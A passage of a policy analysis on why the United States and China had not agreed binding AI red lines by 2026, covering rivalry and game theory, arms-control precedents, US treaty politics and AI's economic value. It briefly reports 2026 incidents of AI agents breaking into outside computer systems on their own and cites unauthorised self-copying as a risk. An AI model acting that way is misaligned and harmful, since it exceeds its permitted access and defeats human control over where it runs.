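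Barnett's argument is about limits on training, and it applies to some red lines better than others. It applies strongly to a ban on AI systems that copy themselves without permission, since one release might be impossible to undo. It applies much less to a promise to keep nuclear launch decisions under human control, because governments control their own launch procedures however many chips exist, and they could still make that promise binding in 2030.

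## Rivalry between the United States and China

More time would have helped only if the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, had wanted a deal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But rivalry evidently does not prevent every kind of agreement, since the two countries' presidents met three times in 2026, opened a dialogue on AI and, by the American account, agreed on a limit to its military use.

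The argument that it prevented binding red lines has four premises:

1. Each country gains from being ahead of the other in AI.
2. Each fears that the other would secretly break an agreement.
3. Neither will therefore accept limits before the other does.
4. An agreement without both would achieve little, because dangerous AI could still come from the country that stayed out.

These premises do not show that a deal is impossible. Even if neither country will go first, a treaty can require both to start on the same day. The argument rules out a deal only with a stronger first premise, that being ahead is worth more than anything mutual restraint could offer.

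### Relative gains and the security dilemma

A government may reject a deal that would leave it better off if it fears that the other side would gain more and later use that advantage against it. Scholars of international relations call this a concern with relative gains. An AI treaty that made both countries safer could still fail because Washington thought it would let China catch up, or because Beijing thought it would make the American lead permanent.

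The security dilemma can arise even if neither country wants an advantage. When one state arms to protect itself, its rival cannot be sure of the purpose and arms too, and both end up less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem is worst when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI poses this problem because a model that finds software flaws can help its owner repair them or break into other people's systems.

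Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the AI talks, called Chinese models "dangerous" in November. He said the best defence was for American labs to stay at the frontier (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). An official in Beijing could make the same argument for Chinese labs.

### Two games

Game theory helps show when such fears rule out a deal. Suppose each country chooses either to restrain its AI development or to race, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers in this table are illustrative, and higher numbers are better for the country choosing.

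| Own choice | Other side restrains | Other side races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrain (both games) | 4 | 0 |
| Race (first game) | 3 | 2 |
| Race (second game) | 5 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the other side shows restraint. In the first game, restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is better if 4*p* > *p* + 2, or *p* > 2/3. Both countries like mutual restraint best, but each will race if it is less than two-thirds sure that the other will show restraint. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If both countries race, they do so out of mistrust, and better information about each other's intentions could be enough to stop them.

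The second game changes one number, the payoff from racing alone, from 3 to 5. Racing is now worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2, which is more than the 4*p* from restraint for any probability *p*. Even a government that is certain of the other's restraint does better by racing, because it gets 5 instead of 4. In this game, which is a prisoner's dilemma, both countries race and get 2 each, although both would get 4 if they both held back.

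A concern with relative gains can turn the first game into the second. Suppose each government adds to its own payoff a fraction *w* of the gap between its payoff and the other side's. The payoffs don't change when both restrain or both race, because there is no gap. But the payoff from racing alone rises from 3 to 3 + 3*w*, and the payoff from restraint alone falls from 0 to −3*w*. The confidence a government needs that the other side will show restraint then rises from 2/3 to 2/3 + *w*. Once *w* reaches one-third, restraint is never the better choice, however confident the government is. A government can therefore refuse restraint even if it cares much more about its own payoff than about the gap.

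The two games also call for different remedies. If early warning lets a country that restrained alone see that its rival is racing and partly catch up, its payoff might rise from 0 to 1. In the first game, the confidence it needs that the other country will restrain itself then falls from two-thirds to one-half. In the second game, racing is still better at every level of trust. A treaty would have to make racing alone less rewarding, for example through penalties that bring its payoff below 4.

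Race framing describes AI development as a contest that one side will win, which amounts to claiming that governments are playing the second game. Trump made this claim after the November meeting when he said "whoever wins SI wins" (SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's term for AI). If the winner takes everything, a country gains far more by racing while the other holds back than by mutual restraint. But the claim would be wrong if the loser could catch up within months, or if the winner lost control of what it had built. Both countries are racing, but this does not show which game they are playing, because countries that distrust each other race in the first game too.

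### What the two governments agreed

In November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included the wording in its written account of the meeting. The statement was not binding and included no means of checking compliance. It also required little of the United States, which had adopted the same policy for its own forces in 2022.

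Trump and Xi held their first meeting of 2026 in Beijing in May, when they chartered joint boards on trade and investment, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). On 20 September, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held economic talks in New York that also covered AI, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. Later that week, at a summit in Washington, the presidents set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and agreed on a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents.

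The channel could matter in an accident. In November, the researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote that if AI agents broke into American or Chinese infrastructure on their own, it was unclear how one government would assure the other that it had not ordered an attack. But Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to report.

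Trump ruled out going further. He told reporters after the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and said the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because they were behind (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned against any drift "toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

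The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made by AI, and not to let AI act autonomously in "major military actions". This agreement covered far more than nuclear weapons, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included it. The word "major" also left room for AI to act autonomously in smaller operations. In September, the Pentagon had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command.

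The Chinese account is more general. According to Global Times (2026), a state newspaper, Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure it always remains under human control. The report does not mention a specific agreement on military decisions. The 2026 understanding is therefore broader than the 2024 statement but has a weaker basis, because its military part rests on what American officials told journalists.

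Trump's tone had softened since September. He now spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that both leaders wanted moderate safety regulations. Such a shift between rounds is consistent with rivalry delaying an agreement but not blocking it permanently. But no reported result of the three meetings limits what either country may build.

Both governments confirmed another round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news outlet 聯合新聞網. It is unclear whether the round took place. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Shared tests would help governments set red lines on AI behaviour, but they can share tests without agreeing to prohibit anything.

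### Chip controls

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. Existing controls covered direct sales, but Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres in other countries. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if a data centre starts using them for this purpose.

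The threshold equals the maximum output of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Barnett's lowest figure for training a dangerous model was 10,000 chips, so the rule restricts projects much smaller than those a treaty on frontier AI would need to cover, and it would be hard to justify as a safety measure alone.

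The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. So the Treasury helped write a restriction on Chinese AI while its secretary, Bessent, was preparing talks with China about AI risks.

The dispute follows the pattern of a security dilemma. BIS said the rule closed a gap in its protection of sensitive technology. Beijing opposed it and threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said China needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump was Xi's best option for stopping it.

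Chinese officials and scholars mostly describe the obstacle as exclusion by the United States. On the day of the chip rule, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about an AI declaration that the United States had reportedly signed with nine other countries. She answered that AI belonged to all humanity and that nobody should form closed, exclusive circles around it, according to *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经. He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States needed to address the "negative factors" it had introduced.

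Others in China accept that the rivalry will last. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told The Straits Times that strategic competition "cannot be easily changed" and that the task was to keep domestic politics from taking over the relationship.

The chip controls would also complicate any agreement on AI development. A common ceiling on training would hold back the United States, as the leader, more than China, so Washington would have a reason to keep the controls as compensation. Beijing would probably not accept a ceiling while the controls stayed in place.

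### The size of the American lead

In September, Trump said the United States led China in AI by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people put the lead at two years. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites a shorter, measured estimate by Emberson, which puts American models around seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

Estimates of the gap may differ partly because people are measuring different things. Bessent said that China was probably "many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The United States could have a long lead in chips but a short lead in models if Chinese developers get more out of their hardware. The gap could also look different if unreleased models were counted.

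If the United States alone delayed its models by six months for safety testing, it would use up most of a seven-month lead over China but only a quarter of a two-year one, so a president who believes in the longer lead should find restraint easier. Chan similarly said that Trump's confidence gave him more leeway to approve talks. But Trump treated the lead as a reason not to share technology: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." His belief in a long lead may have made it easier to hold talks but harder to agree on binding limits.

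Finke's paper discusses how an agreement to limit training compute should end. It assumes that China and the NATO members have signed, so it cannot show that they would sign. But it suggests terms that wary rivals might accept. Finke recommends a fixed first period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. He chose four months because that is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, and members would need time to stay ahead of an outsider building one.

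An exit like this makes misplaced trust less harmful, which helps in the first game but not in the second. Finke also assumes that the signatories consider AI about as dangerous as nuclear war seemed in the 1960s. But Trump said in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good".

### SALT I and the ABM Treaty

All four premises applied to the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1960s, but on 26 May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two arms control agreements in Moscow. The interim agreement, known as SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, put a five-year freeze on the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two sites for defending against such missiles, with at most 100 interceptors per site.

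Missile defence posed a clear security dilemma. A country that could shoot down incoming missiles would be safer, but its rival would lose the ability to retaliate and would probably build more missiles to get through. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, put this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in June 1967. Kosygin rejected it because he saw nothing wrong with defending one's own people. A few years later, Soviet negotiators also wanted limits on missile defences. By then, each government believed it was playing the first game described above, because it expected the other to soon cancel out any advantage from building defences unilaterally.

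The two countries signed these treaties because they were rivals. Each wanted to limit what the other could do, and a state has no such reason to negotiate with an ally. The ABM Treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002, more than ten years after the Soviet Union collapsed. It stayed in force even after the Soviet Union seriously violated it by building a radar near Krasnoyarsk, which Moscow admitted in 1989 was a breach. The fear of cheating was therefore justified, but it did not prevent or end the agreement.

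Rivalry alone is not enough to prevent a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missiles and missile defences in 1972, although conditions then were in some ways more favourable than in 2026. The Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles by the time talks opened in November 1969. Satellites could count launchers, whereas the means of checking AI systems are much less developed. Missile defences were also expensive and unproven, so neither side gave up a working advantage by limiting them.

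The negotiators also left out missiles that carry several warheads aimed at different targets, a technology in which the United States was clearly ahead. Both sides later deployed thousands more warheads. Despite the American lead, many in Congress objected that the freeze allowed the Soviet Union more launchers, about 1,600 on land against 1,054 for the United States. Congress approved the agreement but asked the president to seek equal limits in any later treaty, which reflected a typical concern with relative gains.

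If an AI agreement followed this pattern, the leading country would probably insist on excluding whatever it valued most, which at present is the capability of frontier models. The American lead would have to shrink, or look less valuable, before Washington had the same reasons to agree as in 1972. One pair of treaties is limited evidence for this, but the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed on the biological weapons convention, which shows at least that the treaties were not a fluke.

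### Which red lines rivalry blocks

Rivalry best explains the lack of limits on capability, such as a ceiling on the computing power used for training, because these limits would directly restrict what the two countries compete over. But the evidence is indirect, because neither government had to reject such a limit in public. It consists mainly of Trump's statements and the chip rule, which are evidence about the United States. We know less about what China would have accepted, since nobody put a concrete proposal to it.

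Rivalry explains much less about the lack of agreement on red lines for how AI is used. Bessent himself called the AI race and military limits "two very different" matters and said that human involvement in major operations had "nothing to do with competition". His view is most convincing for nuclear launch, because a government that left this decision to a machine would endanger itself. It therefore has good reason to keep humans in charge whatever its rival does.

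In conventional warfare, however, a country that waits for human approval may lose time against one that does not, so each has some reason to break the rule alone. The understanding that Bessent described would then depend on trust, as restraint does in the first game. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military had sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

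Rivalry is also a poor explanation for the lack of a ban on mass surveillance. A government that gives up mass surveillance loses a means of controlling its own population, but it does not fall behind in AI. A ban would be worth having even if the United States and China did not join, because it would protect people in the countries that did.

Rivalry is only a partial obstacle to red lines on AI behaviour. Neither country gains from a model that copies itself without permission, so both would give up little by forbidding this. But developers would need time to prove compliance before release, and they could lose their lead if foreign competitors did not have to do the same. Shared tests would remove most of that disadvantage if both sides believed the results.

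In 2024, the United States and China agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country gave up an advantage by agreeing, so something other than rivalry must explain why they had not turned the principle into a binding treaty two years later.

Even on general AI regulation, some of Trump's objections did not depend on rivalry with China. After Shenzhen, he told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" rules, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

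## United States policy: a matter of leadership or of structure

Some American objections to AI red lines had nothing to do with China. The contingent view is that these objections depended on who was president, and that a different administration would have led or joined an agreement. The structural view is that any administration would have refused.

The explanation based on leadership depends on Joe Biden's administration having moved towards binding limits and Donald Trump's having reversed American policy after it took office in January 2025. The structural explanation rests on pressures that every president faces. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so limits on developers would mainly affect the United States. The armed forces want to stay free to use AI, and the Constitution lets just over a third of the Senate block a treaty.

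Each view could be right about a different step, because a president might support a mandate to negotiate and still be unable to join the resulting treaty.

### Refusals since January 2025

Three weeks after Trump's inauguration, the United States declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed it (CSIS, *France's AI Action Summit*), including China (Hallam, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, 2025). Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Nover, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, 2025).

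That refusal alone is weak evidence about red lines, because the declaration contained no prohibitions. Britain, which had hosted the first AI safety summit, did not sign either. It cited concerns about national security and "global governance", according to Full Fact's *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025).

The American position at the United Nations hardened over the following year. On 26 August 2025 (the date given by Minkara), the General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue. The United States let the resolution pass by consensus. It was willing to object, since at the same meeting it demanded a vote on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*).

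Four weeks later, on 24 September, the Security Council debated AI. Yoshua Bengio told it about the Global Call, which he and the other signatories had launched two days earlier. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, then said that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control" over AI. He listed "so-called existential risk" among the "ideological fixations" that endangered progress (transcript in United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). In October, American diplomats told the Assembly's disarmament committee that trying to control AI through the UN was "counterproductive" (United States, *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security*, 2025).

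In February 2026, the United States requested a recorded vote on the appointment of the panel's 40 members, and the Assembly approved them by 117 to 2, with two abstentions. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. Ukraine abstained because it objected to a Russian nominee, not because of AI governance. The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, as did Russia and China.

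An administration that opposed even an advisory panel would hardly have agreed to negotiate prohibitions.

Later that month Kratsios led the American delegation to India's AI summit, where he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He also advised other governments against joining international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". Taken literally, this advice rules out declarations as well as treaties.

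But the United States then endorsed the summit's closing text, the New Delhi Declaration, along with 87 other countries (ThePrint, *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). The declaration's principles are voluntary, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026), and its main themes are access to AI, skills and economic growth. The administration was evidently willing to sign a multilateral text that imposed no obligations on it.

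Trump addressed the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, the day 21 countries published their call for control of frontier AI. He rejected international efforts to control the technology, according to Qazinform's *Trump threatens Iran, pushes 'Super Intelligence' and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026). He also criticised recent calls for more regulation, though he added that "we have to be careful" (Financial Express, *Trump's UN Speech*). Within days he had agreed to an AI dialogue with Xi, so he objected less to discussing AI risks than to doing so through the UN.

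CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* attributes the administration's position partly to its aim of getting the world to adopt American technology and partly to its doubts about large-scale risks from AI. Almost any American government would share the aim, but the doubts are more particular to this one, so they are better evidence that the policy was a matter of leadership.

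### What the Biden administration supported

Under Biden, the United States wrote the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it, and all 193 members adopted it without a vote in March 2024. One paragraph calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law, which is close to a red line on use. However, the resolution has no legal force and does not cover military AI.

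The administration also took part in both early safety summits. Vice President Kamala Harris attended the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where the United States signed the declaration and announced its own AI safety institute. The United States joined the ministerial statement on risk thresholds at Seoul in May 2024 and hosted the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes that November. Biden also signed an executive order in 2023 that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump repealed it soon after his inauguration (The Hill, *Vance rips 'excessive' AI regulation at Paris summit*).

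This supports the first premise of the contingent view. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* also found that Kratsios's tone in the Security Council differed from that of earlier American statements. The second premise is much weaker, because nearly every item on this list was voluntary for other states and none prohibited a type of AI model.

In October 2024, the Biden administration gave national security agencies a list of prohibited uses of AI, which included removing humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. A later president can rewrite such a list without anyone else's approval. When Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle on nuclear weapons a month later, they chose a joint understanding rather than a treaty.

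Autonomous weapons policy is the clearest example of both change and continuity between the Biden and Trump administrations. The United States went from accepting talks to opposing them, but neither administration supported a binding ban. In December 2021, Biden's diplomats at the CCW opposed a treaty and suggested a non-binding code of conduct. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. More than 50 states eventually endorsed it, but it bans no weapon. The United States also voted for General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, but these provided for reports and consultations, not treaty negotiations. Under Trump, it voted against the next such resolution in November 2025.

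Supporters of the contingent view can fairly reply that 2024 is too early to judge by. Biden left office before the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems, and a president with his outlook might have wanted firmer rules by then. That is plausible, but it relies on an administration changing its mind rather than on a policy that Trump abandoned.

### The Council of Europe convention

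The Biden administration helped negotiate one binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, and its conduct there is a more direct test. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Its members drafted the convention with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. The Council's ministers adopted the text in May 2024, and the United States signed it on 5 September, the day it opened for signature.

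The convention requires each party to keep its use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must assess the risks of AI systems, make sure people can find out when these systems have affected their rights, and give them a way to complain. They report on progress to a conference of the parties, but no court or inspectorate checks compliance. The convention does not cover national defence, and governments do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security. Most research and development is also exempt until a system is ready for use.

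Parties must apply the convention in full to public authorities and to companies that act for them. For all other private companies, parties must "address" the risks, but may choose whether to apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures".

According to press reports at the time, the United States had asked for an even wider exemption, under which the treaty would have covered companies only if a government opted in. Britain and Canada, among others, supported this exemption, while the European Commission wanted companies covered by default. The final wording was a compromise.

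This matters a great deal for behaviour red lines, which apply mainly to developers. An American government friendly to AI safety thus worked to keep a treaty from imposing requirements on private developers, which is the best single piece of evidence for the structural view.

A less damning reading is possible. The United States stayed in the talks and signed the result, which the Trump administration would almost certainly not have done. American negotiators may also have wanted a text that needed no new laws because Congress was unlikely to pass any, rather than because they were hostile to binding rules on companies.

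The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council members. A year after it opened for signature, it had none. The United States has not ratified it, and Trump has shown no interest in doing so. The European signatories were also slow to ratify, so American reluctance cannot fully explain the delay.

### Two thirds of the Senate

Under the US constitution, the president can ratify a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present consent, which means 67 votes when all 100 take part. Only the president can submit a treaty to the Senate, and a treaty that lacks the votes often waits there for decades. Of the nine adopted treaties whose negotiating times appear earlier, the United States has ratified two, the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. It has signed but not ratified the test ban, the tobacco convention and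 the high-seas treaty. It is also not a party to the UN conventions on the law of the sea and on the rights of the child.

The following votes all took place under Democratic presidents, who had to win over Republican senators.

| Treaty | Year | Senate vote | Republicans in favour | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | 74–26 | 29 | Approved |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1999 | 48–51 | 4 | Rejected |
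| New START, on US and Russian nuclear weapons | 2010 | 71–26 | 13 | Approved |
| Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities | 2012 | 61–38 | 8 | Rejected |
| Kigali Amendment, on refrigerant gases | 2022 | 69–27 | 21 | Approved |

The disabilities convention is the most discouraging case for an AI agreement. It drew on existing American law, and Bob Dole, a former Republican leader of the Senate, came to the chamber in a wheelchair to support it. It still fell five votes short after opponents argued that it would threaten American sovereignty, much the same argument that Kratsios makes about AI.

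However, these votes do not support the strict form of the structural view. Three of the five treaties passed, and the chemical weapons ban, which lets international inspectors into private chemical plants, is the kind of agreement that no American government would accept under that view. Vice President George H. W. Bush presented an American draft of the ban in Geneva in 1984, and his administration signed it nine years later. Presidents of both parties supported it, although by then the United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons, and it has made no similar decision about AI.

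The affected industries supported both of the treaties that won more than 20 Republican votes. American chemical manufacturers supported the 1997 convention, and makers of refrigerants and air conditioners supported the Kigali Amendment, which favoured the newer products they were selling. Five treaty votes are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that the two-thirds requirement is hardest to meet when the affected industry is opposed or indifferent.

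### What a willing administration could have delivered

Suppose Harris had beaten Trump in November 2024 and wanted AI red lines, but the congressional elections had turned out the same. This counterfactual changes little else at the outset, as the minimal-rewrite rule recommends.

Her administration could easily have signed the Paris declaration and voted for the scientific panel. Neither would have brought a prohibition much closer.

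A negotiating mandate is a harder case, because the General Assembly could have voted for one over American opposition. It appointed the panel that way with 117 votes, four more than the mandate for the nuclear ban treaty received. Appointing experts is a much smaller step than starting treaty talks, so many of those 117 countries might have refused to support a mandate. But they did not try to pass one, likely in part because a treaty on AI behaviour would achieve little without the country where most leading developers are based.

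American support would have removed that reason, but it would probably have come with conditions. Judging by the 2024 resolution and the Council of Europe talks, Washington would have wanted to exclude military AI and decide for itself how to regulate companies. The outcome might well have been a mandate for a narrow treaty, such as one on a few government uses of AI.

Harris could also have made some binding commitments without the Senate's two-thirds vote. Presidents often make executive agreements, which bind the country under international law. A president can join one alone if existing law provides the authority to carry it out. The United States joined the Minamata Convention on mercury this way in 2013. Congress can also approve an agreement by simple majorities in both houses, as it did with the SALT I freeze on missile launchers in 1972.

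Human control of nuclear launch was the red line best suited to this route, because American policy already required it. But since 1961, federal law has required a treaty or an act of Congress for any agreement that limits American forces in a militarily significant way, and lawyers could dispute whether a promise to keep humans in control of launch would count as such a limit. Harris would also have needed a partner, and China had not offered to make the principle binding.

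Agreements that a president joins without the Senate's approval are easy to undo. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016. The United States left under Trump in 2020, returned under Biden in 2021, and Trump then ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office. Other governments would have known this history when deciding how much to concede in return for an American president's promise.

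A full treaty would have been out of reach for Harris by the end of 2026. She would have had less than two years, and no UN treaty on the earlier list took less than three from first proposal to adoption. Even with a finished text, she would have needed the votes of at least 20 of the Senate's 53 Republicans. Only the chemical weapons and refrigerant treaties in the table won that many Republican votes.

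The contingent view is therefore fairly convincing about a mandate but unconvincing about a treaty. Replacing Trump with a willing president would probably have made a mandate much more likely, though the chance was low to begin with. It would have made almost no difference to whether the United States was legally bound by general red lines in December 2026.

The example also depends heavily on the word "willing". The Biden administration, which Harris represented at Bletchley, never proposed a binding international ban on any AI behaviour. An ordinary Democratic president would most likely have offered more summits, more shared testing and a more favourable vote at the UN, which falls well short of what the Global Call asked for.

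### What the midterm elections changed

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress (Miller, *Balance of power latest*, 2026). By the next day, they and allied independents had 54 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44, with two races uncalled (The Indian Express, *US midterm election results 2026*, 2026). Republicans had held a 53 to 47 majority before the election (Outlook India, *US Midterm Election Results 2026*, 2026).

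None of this could affect the 2026 deadline, because the new Congress does not meet until January 2027. The new Congress also cannot produce a treaty while Trump is president, because the Senate can approve only treaties that he submits. Trump has also vowed to veto Democratic legislation, according to CityNews' *Democrats win U.S. Senate, ending Republican dominance by harnessing voters' frustration* (2026), and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses.

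CityNews attributes the election result to high prices, the war in Iran and concerns about corruption, so the result is also weak evidence of what voters think about AI. Democratic senators who won on those issues have no particular mandate from their voters on an AI treaty.

The new majority can still hold hearings, call company executives to testify and attach conditions to spending bills that Trump needs. It might get an AI rule into law through such a condition. If the United States banned, say, releasing models that can copy themselves without permission, American negotiators could offer other countries the same rule without first having to change the law at home, though the domestic ban would not bind those countries. The EU's AI Act already gives European negotiators that advantage for certain uses of AI.

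The larger effect may come later. If all Democrats supported a treaty, it would need 11 to 13 Republican votes in the new Senate, depending on the two uncalled races, compared with 20 in the old one. New START won 13 Republican votes. Most of the senators elected in 2026 will serve until January 2033, so they will still be in office when the next president's term begins in January 2029. If that president wants a treaty, the Senate will be less of an obstacle than it would have been for Harris, provided that Democrats keep their gains through the 2028 election and enough Republicans see AI as they once saw nuclear arms control.

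## The economic value of a general-purpose technology

Trump's objection to AI rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" suggests that states have not reached an agreement because AI is useful in so many industries that they will not accept the economic loss from restricting it. This explains the absence of limits on how capable models may become well, but it is a poor explanation for the absence of narrow red lines, which would preserve nearly all of AI's value.

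### Why a ban might cost too much

Economists call a technology general-purpose if many industries can use it, it keeps improving, and it enables inventions in other fields. The steam engine, electricity and the computer are standard examples. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) credits a 1995 paper by Bresnahan and Trajtenberg with describing such technologies as engines of growth. According to *AI and the Economy* (2026), AI meets all three conditions, and the inventions it enables may matter far more than its immediate effects. AI may also spread faster than its predecessors. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) contrasts industrial machinery, which began in a few sectors and regions, with generative AI, which suited customer service, programming, design and education all at once.

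The argument is that if AI can raise output everywhere, a ban could cause economic losses everywhere. Nobody can set an upper limit on those losses, because much of AI's value lies in uses that nobody has invented yet. The benefit of a ban is also uncertain and would be shared by the whole world, while the cost would fall mostly on the countries with AI industries, so those countries refuse to agree to one.

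### Investment, revenue and growth

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent just over $210 billion on capital projects between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the whole year. Most of the quarter's spending was on chips and data centres, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report.

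Revenue from AI is harder to isolate, because these companies sell it together with other services. Amazon's cloud business grew by 39% to $46 billion in the quarter, but that figure includes ordinary storage and web hosting. So far, spending has exceeded income. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together were about $45 billion short after capital spending, compared with a surplus of $36 billion a year earlier.

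Estimates of what AI adds to American growth differ widely. The economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter, according to the first official estimate (Rainey, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, 2026). Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, credited AI-related investment with about 1.3 percentage points of recent growth (EconoTimes, *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*, 2026). The economist Menzie Chinn found a direct effect close to zero (Econbrowser, *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised*, 2026). GDP counts only domestic production, so an imported chip is added as investment and then subtracted as an import. In Chinn's figures, imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from growth as investment in computers and software added. He could not separate out the construction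 of data centres, which is domestic, so the true contribution was probably above zero.

Some of this investment also displaces other projects. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* notes that businesses in parts of the country cannot find construction workers, and that construction excluding data centres has declined since early 2025.

All these figures measure the cost of building AI, not the benefit of using it. *The Agentic Economy* summarises work by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, who argue that a general-purpose technology can look weak in productivity statistics for years because firms first have to reorganise around it. The long-run value of AI could therefore be much larger than current growth figures suggest, or much smaller than investors hope. A government that restrained AI would lose the construction boom long before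 it knew how large that value was.

### From the value of AI to the cost of a red line

The argument moves too quickly from the value of AI to the cost of a ban. Suppose AI is worth *V* a year to a country and a prohibition removes a share *s* of that value. People recover a fraction *r* of the loss by other means, and compliance costs *k*. The annual cost of the prohibition is then

*C* = *s* × *V* × (1 − *r*) + *k*.

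Suppose *V* is $1 trillion (an invented figure), people recover half of any loss, and *k* is ignored. A ban that removes 0.1% of the value then costs $0.5 billion a year, and one that removes 20% costs $100 billion. If AI turns out to be worth ten times as much, the narrow ban costs only $5 billion a year, but the broad one costs $1 trillion. Being a general-purpose technology makes *V* large and uncertain but does not determine *s*, which depends on what the red line forbids.

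Chemistry is also useful in almost every industry, and states banned chemical weapons without giving up fertiliser or plastics.

### What three red lines would cost

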